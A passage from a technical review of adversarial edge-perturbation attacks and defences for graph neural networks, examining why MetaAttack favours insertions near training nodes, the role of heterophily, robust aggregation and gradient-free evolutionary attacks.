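Deletion removes m same-class neighbours from each training node, so the neighbourhood shrinks and S falls below 1. The proof again treats spread and means separately. For the spread, Li and colleagues argue that ln S + 1/S increases for all S above ln 2 (about 0.69), so that a larger neighbourhood always gives a larger value than a smaller one. This step appears to be wrong. The derivative in the proof contains a factor of 1/ln 2, which comes from a base-2 logarithm, but the divergence formula needs the natural logarithm. With the natural logarithm, ln S + 1/S has its minimum at S = 1 and rises on both sides of it. The base-2 version also gives an impossible result, since log₂ S + 1/S − 1 equals −0.04 at S = 0.9. If the means were equal, the spread would account for the whole divergence, which can't be negative.

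Theorem 4.1 still holds, since it only involves values of S above 1, where both versions increase. For Theorem 5.1, the correction reverses the comparison of the spreads. Shrinking a neighbourhood by a small fraction s through deletion changes the spread part of the divergence slightly more than enlarging it by the same fraction, with a difference of about 2s³/3 per feature. The theorem therefore has to depend on the means.

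There the argument is sound, despite a small slip in the published algebra. Insertion raises the weight of the other class by

m(1 + hk)/((k + 1)(k + 1 + m)),

and deletion raises it by

m(1 − h)k/((k + 1)(k + 1 − m)).

Insertion raises the weight more than deletion does whenever m < 1 + (2h − 1)k, which the condition (2h − 1)t > Δ guarantees. In the example with k = 4, h = 0.8, a 5% budget and half the nodes in the training set, insertion raises the weight from 0.16 to 0.22, and deletion only to 0.17. Most of a node's neighbours share its class, so losing one of these hardly changes the mixture, while adding a neighbour from the other class changes it noticeably.

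Whether the means outweigh the spread depends on how far apart the classes are, and the theorem has no condition on that. In the example above, insertion causes the larger shift only if the classes differ by more than about a fifth of a standard deviation per feature, which is easy to satisfy. With 10% training nodes, the requirement rises to about two thirds of a standard deviation. Cora may well not meet it, because it has 1,433 features, one per word, and many of the words probably have little to do with a document's subject. The theorem as published doesn't apply in that setting anyway, because Δk/(t(k + 1)) is 0.4, which violates the first condition. Li and colleagues consider their conditions generally satisfied, but this one fails with a 5% budget and 10% training nodes, which is one of the most common settings in this literature.

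None of this makes deletion the better attack in practice, because a linear classifier separates classes mainly by their means, and insertion is the stronger attack on the means. Another explanation for the imbalance is that in a sparse graph like Cora, an attacker has far more edges to add than to remove. To rule this out, Li and colleagues built a dense graph of two classes with 150 nodes each, in which every node is linked to all the others in its class and to none in the other. This makes the numbers of possible insertions and deletions about equal. Insertions still made up between 72% and 93% of MetaAttack's changes, depending on the budget. But with no links between the classes at the start, h is 1, and deleting an edge doesn't move the expected mean of a neighbourhood. This is the easiest possible case for insertion, so a dense graph with some links between its classes would have been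 a harder test.

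## The claim that attacks work by linking unlike nodes

Before Li and colleagues proposed a data-distribution explanation, the usual, simpler one was that linking nodes of different classes mixes their features, which makes the averages a GNN relies on misleading. On this view, these heterophilous edges are harmful wherever they lie in the graph, and gradients only help find the worst ones.

### What effective attacks change

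Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, examined attacks that change a single edge. They used Nettack (Zügner and colleagues, 2018), which tries to make a model misclassify one chosen node. On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed (a larger citation network with three classes), they collected 424 effective changes. All 424 increased heterophily, and all but one added an edge.

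They also proved a theorem for an idealised homophilous graph, in which each node's features are a noisy copy of its class label and the model is a two-layer linear GNN with fixed weights. Changing one edge can raise the attack loss of a target node only if the change links nodes of different classes or removes a link between nodes of the same class. This is because a node has more neighbours from its own class than from any other, and the model has learned to rely on this, so only a change that reduces that lead can lower the margin. Changes at the target itself do more harm than changes further away.

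In graphs where linked nodes tend to differ, the kind of edge that does harm depends on how many neighbours the nodes have. If both ends of the new edge have many neighbours, linking nodes of the same class can be harmful. If either end has few, linking nodes of different classes remains harmful, because that node's own features still count for a lot in its average. Zhu and colleagues tested this on FB100, a Facebook network with two classes, where only about half of the edges join nodes of the same class. Half of the effective insertions there joined nodes with the same true class, but every one of them joined nodes that the GCN had assigned to different classes. The attack therefore depends on whether the model classifies two nodes differently, which on homophilous graphs usually coincides with a difference in their true classes.

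An exhaustive search gives similar evidence without depending on how Nettack chooses edges. In *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a GCN, froze it, and tried every single-edge change at every node. On Cora, an insertion could change the prediction for 79.6% of the nodes and a deletion for 14.3%. On Citeseer, the figures were 84.7% and 13.8%. Wherever a deletion worked, some insertion worked too. One change flipped the prediction even for a node of degree 12 whose neighbors within two steps all belonged to its own class.

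### Why a few neighbours can move an average

Take a node whose neighbourhood, including the node itself, has n members with the mean h. A new neighbour with the feature x moves the mean by

(x − h)/(n + 1).

Unlike neighbours and targets with few links are therefore both what one would expect an attacker to look for.

Nothing in the formula limits how far one neighbour can drag the mean. Statisticians describe this weakness with the breakdown point, the smallest share of the values that an opponent must control to push the result arbitrarily far. For a mean, a single value is enough, so the breakdown point tends to zero as the sample grows. For a median it is one half. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, proposed a smooth alternative that a network can be trained with, the Soft Medoid. It is a weighted average in which value i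 has a weight proportional to

exp(−(1/T) Σⱼ |xⱼ − xᵢ|),

so that values far from all the others hardly count. The temperature T sets how sharply the weights fall. Its breakdown point is also one half, as is that of the Soft Median in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021).

A small invented neighbourhood shows the difference, with T = 1.

| Values | Mean | Median | Soft Medoid |
|---|---|---|---|
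| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| the same and −2 | 0.63 | 1.25 | 1.36 |
| the same and −20 | −3.88 | 1.25 | 1.37 |
| the same and three times −20 | −9.25 | −9.50 | −13.21 |

One inserted neighbour can move the mean arbitrarily far but barely affects the other two. Three inserted neighbours make up half of the values and can corrupt all three averages. A node with a single neighbour reaches that point after two insertions, so no way of averaging can protect it against more than one.

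Real features are bounded, and Geisler and colleagues treat the breakdown point only as a proxy. But they also examined a GCN under a Nettack attack and found that adversarial neighbours making up about 25% of a neighbourhood were enough to move its average outside the region spanned by the clean neighbours.

If weak averaging is a cause of the damage, replacing the mean should reduce it. Chen and colleagues replaced the mean in the GCN with the median, changed nothing else, and attacked 1,000 test nodes with Nettack, using budgets of one to five edges. When Nettack changed the targets' own edges on Cora, the GCN kept 14% accuracy and the median version kept 31%, averaged across budgets and weighted by budget size. The two were equally accurate on clean data. The mean therefore explains part of the damage, but the median version still got more than two thirds of its targets wrong. The median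 also fails when new edges outnumber a node's existing neighbours, as five new edges do for most nodes.

Another remedy is to keep a node's own features, which an attack on edges can't change, separate from those of its neighbours. Zhu and colleagues proved that in their idealised graph, giving more weight to the node itself reduces the harm from an effective change. They then tested several existing models with this design against poisoning by MetaAttack, with 20% of Cora's edges changed. The GCN's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 32.0%, much further than in Li and colleagues' experiments with the same share of edges changed. The models that keep features separate ended between 48.3% and 74.6%. These results support the claim about mixing, but they would also follow from Li and colleagues' explanation, because features that no edge can alter keep training and test nodes alike.

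### The objection from DICE

DICE also links nodes of different classes, yet on Cora it is hardly better than random flips. This suggests that heterophily alone does not explain why gradient-based attacks do so much damage.

Part of the answer is that random insertions already often join different classes. With seven classes of equal size, six out of seven random pairs would do so, and DICE improves little on random insertion. With two equal classes, only half of the random pairs would, so DICE should do noticeably more damage than random insertion. For a rough check, the table gives the accuracy of a GCN in experiments by Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), who changed up to 25% of the edges before training in *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*.

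| Graph | Classes | Clean | Random | DICE | MetaAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polblogs | 2 | 95.7 | 81.3 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Pubmed | 3 | 85.7 | 84.1 | 81.7 | 46.1 |
| Citeseer | 6 | 72.5 | 70.4 | 67.7 | 57.6 |
| Cora | 7 | 83.7 | 77.6 | 76.2 | 53.1 |

DICE lowers accuracy by 10 points more than random changes on Polblogs, where it does about three quarters of MetaAttack's damage, but by only 1.4 points more on Cora. Citeseer fits this pattern less well, since DICE does twice the damage of random changes there despite the six classes. Mixing the classes seems to explain much of the damage on Polblogs, which crowding around the smaller set could not explain, and much less of it on the citation networks. Even on Polblogs, though, DICE did less than a third of MetaAttack's damage with a 5% budget.

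Defenders of the older view reply that an edge's effect depends on which unlike nodes it joins. Zhu and colleagues state that their theorem has no converse, and that an edge can reduce homophily without being an effective attack. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) attacked a GCN on Cora-ML by linking each target to the nodes of one wrong class whose features were closest to the target's. Among targets with a single neighbour, the median node withstood more than ten such edges. In the exhaustive search on Cora, one well-chosen edge succeeded against four nodes out of five. The graphs and the training differ somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. As the formula for the mean implies, a neighbour from another class does little harm if its features are close to the average it joins.

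Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, turned this reply into a measure. They define the noise of a new edge between a target u and another node v as

noise(u,v) = dissimilarity(u,v) / √((nᵤ + 1)(nᵥ + 1)),

where nᵤ and nᵥ are the sizes of the two neighbourhoods before the insertion, each including the node itself. The denominator comes from the GCN's own mixing weights. The dissimilarity is the cross-entropy between the model's outputs for the two nodes, so it is large when the model confidently puts them in different classes. For a fixed target, the most harmful partner is an unlike node with few links of its own. The degree term alone is worth about a factor of two on Cora. An edge between two nodes with four neighbours each gets a weight of 1/6, and one between two nodes with a single neighbour each gets 1/3.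 DICE ignores both the degrees and the model's outputs.

Fang and colleagues analyse only insertions that target one node of a fixed model in a homophilous graph, and within those limits the reply is convincing. It's less convincing for poisoning. Zhan and Pei's version of MetaAttack that avoided training nodes could still pick unlike partners with few links, yet it did no better than DICE. The aimed version of DICE showed that position alone isn't enough either. On Cora, at least, a strong poisoning attack seems to need both unlike neighbours and the right nodes to attach them to.

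### Changes that alter the true class

It is also unclear whether all of the damage is real. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after its brightness changes by a few levels, but if an attacker replaces all three of a node's neighbours, the node's old label may no longer be correct.

Gosch and colleagues studied this on synthetic graphs of 1,000 nodes in two classes. Each node links to any given node of its own class with a probability of 0.63% and to any given node of the other class with a probability of 0.15%, which gives about as many edges of each kind per node as in Cora. The features follow normal distributions whose means are K standard deviations apart. Because these probabilities and distributions are known, one can compute the most probable class of a new node from its features, its links and the labels of the other nodes, and no classifier can do better on average than choosing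 that class.

When K = 1, each link to a class A node multiplies the odds in favour of class A by 0.63/0.15 = 4.2, and each link to a class B node divides them by 4.2. Typical features of a class A node contribute a factor of about 1.65. A node with these features, three neighbours in A and one in B therefore has odds of 4.2² × 1.65, or 29 to 1, in favour of A. Adding three links to class B changes the odds to 1.65/4.2, which is 2.5 to 1 in favour of B. A prediction of A now contradicts this evidence, but the usual robustness test still counts B as the error.

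This happens often under ordinary budgets. At K = 1, one inserted edge changed the most probable class of 9.1% of the test nodes, two edges changed it for 25.7%, three for 46.8% and four for 66.6%. The shares are lower when the features are more informative, for example 14.3% with three edges at K = 3. The odds are the same whichever node of class B the attacker picks, so DICE and the attacks that choose the closest or the most distant nodes of the other class all change the right answer equally often, however differently they affect a GNN.

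GNNs also err in the opposite direction. Gosch and colleagues call a model over-robust when it keeps its prediction even though the most probable class has changed. With K = 0.5 and a budget equal to the node's degree, over-robustness made up 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness against links to the closest nodes of the other class, and 11.4% against Nettack. Spreading the known labels along the edges after the GCN's prediction reduced the 30.3% to 20.9% without loss of accuracy. They also stress that many graphs within the same budgets are truly adversarial, meaning that the correct class stays the same but the model's prediction changes.

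Probably little of the damage in the poisoning experiments on Cora is spurious in this way. With 10% training nodes and a 10% budget, MetaAttack changes an average of only 0.2 links per node outside the training set. If Cora behaved like the synthetic graphs at K = 1, that would alter the most probable class of 2 or 3% of those nodes, while the GCN loses 11.9 points of accuracy. The attack changes far more links per training node, 2.3 on average. Many training nodes then have labels that conflict with their neighbourhoods, and the model learns from them much as it would from mislabelled examples.

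The most probable class may also be the wrong standard. The subject of a document doesn't change because someone adds three misleading citations to it. Gosch and colleagues measure what an ideal observer could infer from the graph. That is the appropriate test of a classifier given only the graph, but a victim of fraud would still call the result an error.

### Removing unlike neighbours

If heterophilous edges cause the damage, deleting them before training should undo it. The simplest such defence deletes an edge if the two documents it links have a Jaccard similarity close to zero. This similarity is the number of words the documents share divided by the number that occur in either. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the defence raised the GCN's accuracy on Cora after MetaAttack from 53.1% to 75.3%, recovering almost three quarters of the accuracy lost to the attack.

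But the attackers in these tests did not try to hide. In *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied attackers who do, and who add new nodes, such as fake accounts, to the graph of a fixed model. Such an attacker can imitate any inserted edge between u and v by placing a new node between them and choosing its features so that the model makes the same prediction for u as it would with the edge. The attacker can then optimise those features further. Chen and colleagues used this to prove that, for a linear GNN, injection can do at least as much harm as editing edges, with no larger budget.

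But each optimisation step makes the new node less similar to its target, so the node stands out. They proved, again in an idealised graph, that injection does no more harm than edge insertion if the defender deletes every edge whose endpoints are less similar than the least similar pair linked in the original graph. In their experiments with such defences, ordinary injection did less damage than editing edges.

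They then added a term to the attacker's objective that penalises the loss of similarity between neighbours, so that the new nodes had to resemble their targets, and the attack worked again. Across 38 defended models and six datasets, it broke the defences based on homophily and did more damage than earlier injection attacks. Harm therefore doesn't require extreme dissimilarity, since a neighbour can pass a similarity test and still push the average in a damaging direction. This doesn't refute the older view, because the penalty limits the mismatch without removing it, and because similarity here refers to features, while an injected node has no true class.

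Geisler and colleagues had reached a similar verdict on pruning in 2020 by computing certificates, which guarantee that no attack of a given size can change a prediction. They scored each model by adding up, over all attack sizes, the share of nodes whose predictions were both correct and certified. For insertions on Cora-ML, a plain GCN scored 0.21 and a GCN with Jaccard pruning 0.01, so pruning that works against a particular attack may offer no general protection. Their Soft Medoid, combined with a method that gives each node more neighbours, scored 0.66 but lowered clean accuracy from 82.3% to 77.0%.

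The defence of Jia and colleagues, called KCES, no longer compares neighbours directly. It first sorts the nodes into clusters by their averaged features and uses the clusters as provisional labels ŷ. It then computes the quantity

2ŷᵀH⁻¹ŷ / N,

where H records how similar the averaged features of each pair of nodes are and N is the number of nodes. This quantity is large when similar nodes carry different labels, and with the true labels it appears in an upper bound on the test error. KCES scores each edge by how much the quantity changes when the edge is removed, and deletes the edges with the highest scores. The share to delete, between 10% and 90%, is chosen for the best accuracy on the validation nodes.

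After MetaAttack, KCES restores the GCN's accuracy on Cora to 83.0%, within a point of its clean accuracy. On Pubmed it raises accuracy from 46.1% to 86.5%, slightly above the clean value, while Jaccard pruning reaches 84.2%. Deleting the edges with the lowest scores makes accuracy worse, so the score does identify edges that affect accuracy. On ogbn-arxiv, under a gradient attack designed for large graphs, KCES recovers only part of the lost accuracy, reaching 58.6% compared with 69.3% on the clean graph.

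Such recoveries don't prove that heterophily caused the damage. KCES raised the GCN's accuracy from 56.2% to 76.3% on the unattacked Flickr graph, so a gain after pruning doesn't prove that the deleted edges were the attacker's. On Cora, most of MetaAttack's edges join unlike nodes and nearly all of them touch training nodes, so a defence that deletes them removes both the mixture of classes and the difference between training and test neighbourhoods.

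## What the gradient itself contributes

The last two explanations describe which edges an attack chooses, but not how the gradient leads it to them. Yoon and colleagues argue that the chosen edges cluster around the training nodes because of how MetaAttack computes its gradient, and that this limits the attack. Li and colleagues treat the same clustering as the source of the attack's strength. Deciding between these views requires examining the components of the meta-gradient.

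### The two terms of the meta-gradient

An edge can raise the attack loss in two ways. It changes the neighbourhoods from which the trained model makes its predictions, and it changes the weights that training produces. By the chain rule,

dL/da = ∂L/∂a + ∂L/∂θ × dθ/da,

where L is the attack loss, a is the entry of the adjacency matrix for one pair of nodes, and θ stands for the surrogate's weights after training. The first term is the direct effect with the weights held fixed. The second is the effect through training. Training starts from random weights that don't depend on the graph and takes T steps of size α, so

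dθ/da = −α Σₜ d/da (∂L_sur/∂θₜ), with t running from 0 to T − 1.

The surrogate minimises the loss L_sur, which counts only training nodes. If flipping an edge doesn't change the predictions for any training node, it doesn't change any training step either, so the second term for that edge is zero.

In a two-layer GCN, an edge affects a training node's prediction if it connects to that node or to one of its direct neighbours, though the effect is much weaker if it connects only to a neighbour. For example, if every node has four neighbours, both layers take plain averages, and a new edge joins two groups whose features differ by 1, then to first order the value of the node at each end moves by 0.24 and that of each of its neighbours by 0.04. If 10% of the nodes are training nodes, an edge between a training node and a non-training node moves the training nodes' values by about 0.27 in total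 on average, compared with about 0.03 for an edge between two non-training nodes.

The four-node graph shows how the two terms add up. Nodes 1 and 3 are labeled, and the attack loss is computed on the test nodes, 2 and 4. Training is again a single step that gives a weight of 1 on the clean graph.

| Inserted edge | Direct term | Term through training | Score | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
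| 1–3 (both labelled) | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 1–4 (one labelled) | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 2–3 (one labelled) | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 2–4 (neither labelled) | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

With as many test nodes as training nodes, the best edge is 2–4, between the two test nodes. Adding 16 test nodes, in linked pairs like the original ones, leaves only 10% of the nodes labelled. A wrong weight then harms 18 test nodes instead of 2, so the score of edge 1–3 rises from 0.46 to 4.1, while that of 2–4 stays at 0.64. With 18 labelled nodes and 2 test nodes, a single edge barely moves the weight. If the training loss is averaged over the labelled nodes, so that the clean weight is still 1, an edge like 1–3 scores only 0.05.

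In this example, the gradient term that passes through training grows with the number of test nodes per training node, which would explain why MetaAttack concentrates on whichever set is smaller. When there are few training nodes, each one strongly influences the weights that the model applies to every node. When there are many, the direct term dominates, so the attack concentrates on the test nodes.

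Yoon and colleagues measured the two parts on Citeseer with ten training steps. The direct part was about equally large in all regions of the graph. The part through training was much larger for pairs that include a training node, so they call it "the bias towards training nodes". They leave the factor ∂L/∂θ out of their comparison because it doesn't depend on which edge the attacker flips. But this factor multiplies only the part through training, so it affects that part's weight relative to the direct part. In the example above, this factor grows with the number of test nodes. The word "bias" is somewhat misleading, because a large value for the part through training can be a correct estimate of how much harm an edge does.

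### Removing the term through training

Li and colleagues tested how much the second term contributes by removing it in two ways. The "detached" variant of MetaAttack retrains the surrogate before every flip but treats its weights as constants when differentiating. The "fixed" variant trains the surrogate only once, on the clean graph. They ran each version with both attack losses, L_self on the unlabelled nodes and L_train on the training nodes. The table gives the results on Cora with a 10% budget. The edge counts are for a graph with 10% training nodes, and "test" again covers everything outside the training set.

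| Attack | Train–train edges | Train–test edges | Test–test edges | Accuracy, 10% training | Accuracy, 80% training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 83.56 | 88.87 |
| MetaAttack, L_self | 60 | 442 | 3 | 71.62 | 80.32 |
| Detached, L_self | 0 | 73 | 433 | 81.73 | 81.44 |
| Fixed, L_self | 0 | 77 | 429 | 82.80 | 83.53 |
| MetaAttack, L_train | 73 | 432 | 1 | 73.37 | 88.35 |
| Detached, L_train | 74 | 431 | 1 | 79.94 | 87.52 |
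| Fixed, L_train | 76 | 422 | 8 | 79.63 | 89.56 |

With L_self and 10% training nodes, removing the second term shifts most of the edges to the test nodes and cuts the accuracy loss from 11.9 points to 1.8 for the detached variant and 0.8 for the fixed one. Yoon and colleagues found the same on Citeseer, where their version without retraining, which also keeps the weights fixed, spread its edges more evenly than MetaAttack and did less harm.

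These results alone can't separate the effect of where the edges are placed from the second term's other effects, because both change together. The L_train rows come closer. In them, MetaAttack and its detached variant place almost exactly the same number of edges in each region, yet MetaAttack lowers accuracy by 10.2 points and the detached variant by 3.6. The term through training must therefore also help choose which nodes to join within a region. A likely reason for the gap is that the meta-gradient finds edges that still do harm after retraining, while a gradient with constant weights finds edges that harm the current model, and retraining can undo much of that harm.

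The detached variants also show roughly how much edge position matters without this advantage. The L_train variant, whose edges nearly all touch training nodes, does about twice the damage of the L_self variant, most of whose edges don't. Concentrating edges on the training nodes therefore helps, but on Cora it explains only part of MetaAttack's lead.

The second term matters much less when 80% of the nodes are training nodes. In that setting, MetaAttack with L_self lowers accuracy by 8.6 points, and its detached variant lowers it by 7.4. This fits the example with many labelled nodes, where nearly all of the score came from the direct term.

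### Why PGD crowds in one study and spreads out in another

Li and colleagues report that PGD puts almost all its edges around the training nodes. Yoon and colleagues report that PGD spreads its edges out, and conclude that only attacks that use the meta-gradient place edges unevenly. These findings seem to conflict, but Li and colleagues also ran PGD with both losses, and the placement changed completely with the loss.

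| PGD version | Graph and budget | Two training nodes | One training node | None | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, training nodes in the loss | Cora, 10% | 22% | 77% | 0% | 5.6 |
| Li, unlabelled nodes in the loss | Cora, 10% | 1% | 25% | 74% | 0.0 |
| Yoon, cross-entropy | Citeseer, 5% | 2% | 30% | 68% | 0.6 |
| Yoon, margin loss | Citeseer, 5% | 4% | 31% | 65% | 3.0 |

Yoon and colleagues don't say which nodes their PGD loss includes. Their edges are distributed much like those in Li and colleagues' version that includes unlabelled nodes, and their cross-entropy attack is just as harmless on Cora. The choice of nodes in the loss very probably explains the conflict.

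If so, the conclusion that only meta-gradients cause crowding is wrong. An attack whose loss counts training nodes will change edges near those nodes even with fixed weights, because no other edges affect that loss much. When the loss counts unlabelled nodes, only the term through training, not the direct term, steers the attack towards the training nodes. Yoon and colleagues' explanation therefore holds for the usual version of MetaAttack but not for gradient attacks in general.

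### Does the crowding limit the attack?

Yoon and colleagues argue that MetaAttack misses harmful edges between unlabelled nodes. With a 5% budget on Citeseer, it made roughly 180 changes, of which an average of 0.5 joined two unlabelled nodes, although such pairs make up about four fifths of all node pairs in the graph. Their attack, Metacon, keeps the meta-gradient but changes the surrogate's training loss so that unlabelled nodes also influence the weights.

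Since the labels of these nodes are unknown, Metacon adds a contrastive loss, a training objective that needs no labels. It makes a second copy of the graph with some edges removed at random, and compares the surrogate's predictions on the two copies:

L_sur = L_ce + λL_con.

L_ce is the cross-entropy on the training nodes, and λ weights the contrastive loss. In Metacon-S, this loss is low when a node's predictions agree across the two copies and differ from those for other nodes. Comparing every pair of nodes takes about four times the memory of MetaAttack. A second version, Metacon-D, instead compares the columns of the prediction matrix, one for each class, and needs only slightly more memory than MetaAttack. Yoon and colleagues prove that the contrastive loss of Metacon-S is an upper bound on the cross-entropy for a linear GCN with balanced classes and one further assumption about the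 predictions. Lowering the contrastive loss should therefore train the surrogate for roughly the same task as the missing labels would.

On Cora and Citeseer, Metacon-S places more edges between unlabelled nodes than MetaAttack does and fewer around the training nodes. With a 5% budget, the two versions of Metacon lower a GCN's accuracy by 1.4 to 2.0 points more than MetaAttack on Cora, Citeseer and Polblogs, and by 0.4 to 0.7 points more on Cora-ML. Some of these differences are close to the variation between runs. They also depend on the model attacked. Against GraphSAGE, a GNN that handles a node's own features separately from those of its neighbours, Metacon-S lowers accuracy by 3.0 points more than MetaAttack on Citeseer. Against GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, it lowers accuracy slightly less than MetaAttack on Polblogs.

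Yoon and colleagues also tried adding a different term to the surrogate's loss, which rewards it for reconstructing the graph's links. This term also involves the unlabelled nodes, but it weakened the attack on Citeseer, where accuracy rose from 65.9% under MetaAttack to 70.2%. So involving unlabelled nodes isn't enough, and the added term has to resemble the victim's task. This suggests that part of Metacon's gain may come from a better surrogate and not from the new positions of the edges.

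Crowding isn't enough for a strong attack either. On Citeseer, EpoAtk placed every one of its edges next to a training node and lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, compared with 8.0 for MetaAttack. PGD with the margin loss placed about two thirds of its edges between unlabelled nodes and lowered accuracy by 3.0 points. Together with the ablations, these results suggest that MetaAttack searches roughly the right part of the graph and that a somewhat wider search could improve it slightly. They don't support the stronger claim that its focus on training nodes is mainly a defect.

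### Errors on yes-or-no edges

The scores themselves may be wrong, because they are only straight-line approximations. For a model with fixed weights, the exact effect of an insertion is the integral of the derivative over the whole flip,

change in loss = ∫₀¹ (∂L/∂a) da.

Most attacks replace this integral with the derivative at the edge's current value. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) showed that the derivative can vary considerably as the edge's value goes from 0 to 1. Their attack, AtkSE, first uses the ordinary gradient to select 64 candidate edges. It then averages each candidate's derivative at the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and flips the edge with the best average.

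On the four-node graph with fixed weights, this averaging works well for insertions. The ordinary score for inserting 2–4 is 0.64, and the average of the five derivatives is 0.68, which matches the actual rise in loss. For deleting edge 1–2, averaging improves the score from 0.00 to 0.02, but the actual rise is 0.04. In a large graph, an edge with an ordinary score of zero would never be among the 64 candidates, so AtkSE can correct the scores only of edges that already rank near the top. It also doesn't retrain the surrogate at the intermediate values, so the average doesn't account for how the effect through training varies over the flip.

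AtkSE deals with two other sources of error. One is the surrogate's random starting weights. In 500 retrainings on the same graph, the gradient of one edge averaged about 0.004 and that of a more harmful edge about 0.007, but the two ranges overlapped, so a single training run could rank them in the wrong order. AtkSE reduces this variation by adding 0.8 times the previous round's accumulated gradient to the new gradient. The other is noise in the node features, which AtkSE reduces by averaging gradients over five slightly altered copies of the features.

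In Liu and colleagues' tests with a 5% budget, AtkSE lowered a GCN's accuracy by 0.9 points more than MetaAttack on Citeseer, about 2 points more on Cora and Cora-ML, and 4.3 points more on Polblogs. When they removed the averaging over the flip, AtkSE's effect shrank by 0.9 to 1.3 points, so the correction seems useful but small. In the later comparison by Yoon and colleagues, AtkSE did 2.1 to 6.1 points less damage than MetaAttack on all four graphs, so even the small gain may depend on the settings.

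### Budget spent on nodes already misclassified

An attacker can also compute an accurate gradient of the wrong objective. The attacker wants to cause as many errors as possible, but accuracy has no useful derivative because it counts correct predictions, so it stays constant under tiny changes and then jumps. Attackers therefore differentiate a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) argued in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* that using this substitute wastes part of the attack budget.

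If p is the probability that the model assigns to a node's correct class, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to p is −1/p. A node with p = 0.1 therefore has a weight of 10 in the attacker's gradient, and one with p = 0.4 has a weight of 2.5. Suppose an edge flip in a two-class problem lowers one node's probability from 0.7 to 0.2 and leaves another node at 0.6. The first node is already misclassified, so the attacker should move on to the second. With cross-entropy, the attacker instead favours edges that push the first node down further, which gives that node still more weight in the next round.

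Liu and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy with p itself and called the resulting attack GraD. In the simple model with two classes and a single value h for each node, the two objectives differ in how strongly they respond to a small change in h.

| Probability of the right class | Cross-entropy, 1 − p | GraD, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

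The cross-entropy responds most to nodes that are already clearly wrong, while GraD responds most to nodes on the border between classes, where a small change can alter the prediction. As one would expect from this difference, Liu and colleagues found fewer nodes with very high or very low confidence after GraD's attack on the citation networks than after MetaAttack.

In the original GraD experiments with a 5% budget, GraD lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora to 71.4%, while MetaAttack lowered it to 75.8%. On Polblogs, the accuracies were 69.5% under GraD and 75.8% under MetaAttack. But Yoon and colleagues measured almost no difference on Cora, with 76.8% for GraD and 76.9% for MetaAttack, and found GraD slightly weaker on Citeseer. The main GraD results come from the full citation graphs, while Yoon and colleagues used only the largest connected component of each, which may explain part of the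 discrepancy.

The waste also may not matter much in poisoning. An edge that worsens the prediction for an already misclassified node does no further damage when the weights are fixed, but Li and colleagues point out that after retraining it can still distort the weights and cause errors elsewhere. They tried MetaAttack with a loss that counts only correctly classified nodes. With 10% training nodes and a 10% budget, this loss lowered accuracy on Polblogs to 68.1%, compared with 70.4% for cross-entropy. On Cora, cross-entropy was more damaging, with accuracy at 71.6% compared with 74.4%, and on Citeseer the two were nearly level.

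### Searching without gradients

An attacker might do better without gradients if they are inexact and need a substitute objective. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *EvA* with an evolutionary search against models with fixed weights. They point out that a gradient evaluates each edge flip separately, while the effects of several flips can interact. On Cora-ML, they found pairs of edges where flipping either edge alone changes the loss in one direction but flipping both changes it in the other.

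The attack, also called EvA, works on lists of edge flips, each as long as the budget allows. In the main experiments, it starts with 1,024 random lists and repeats the following steps 500 times.

1. Apply each list to the graph and measure the accuracy of the frozen model. The lower the accuracy, the better the list.
2. Draw lists at random in pairs, and keep the better of each pair as a parent.
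3. Combine parents by cutting their lists at random points and joining pieces from both.
4. Replace about 1% of the entries with new random flips. Each new flip must touch a node under attack that the model still classifies correctly.

The search needs only the model's predictions, so it also works for objectives that are hard to differentiate. For example, Akhondzadeh and colleagues used it to reduce the number of predictions that a defender can certify as robust.

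The experiments are inductive, so the test nodes and their edges join the graph only after training, and the attacker then changes edges. Akhondzadeh and colleagues chose this design because they consider transductive tests of evasion misleading. They used 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The attacker's budget is a percentage of the edges that touch the test nodes, so a 5% budget on Cora-ML allows only about 75 edge flips.

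The table shows the accuracy of a GCN on Cora-ML, which is 81.1% without an attack. PRBCD is a gradient attack by Geisler and colleagues (2021) that saves memory by computing derivatives for only a random block of node pairs at a time. The first three rows are versions of the evolutionary search without some of the improvements.

| Attack | 2% budget | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with cross-entropy | 80.3 | 78.9 | 76.9 | 75.1 |
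| The same with targeted replacements | 76.7 | 72.5 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| Search with accuracy | 69.4 | 54.0 | 48.3 | 44.4 |
| EvA (accuracy and targeted replacements) | 69.0 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.7 |
| PRBCD | 73.2 | 66.5 | 58.5 | 52.7 |

With a 5% budget, EvA lowers accuracy by 28 points, or about 79 of the 281 test nodes, which is roughly one new error per flip. PRBCD causes about half as many errors. Across all their experiments, Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that EvA lowers accuracy by about 11 points more on average than the best previous attack. So a destructive evasion attack doesn't need gradients, and the best gradient attacks do far less damage than the strongest possible attack.

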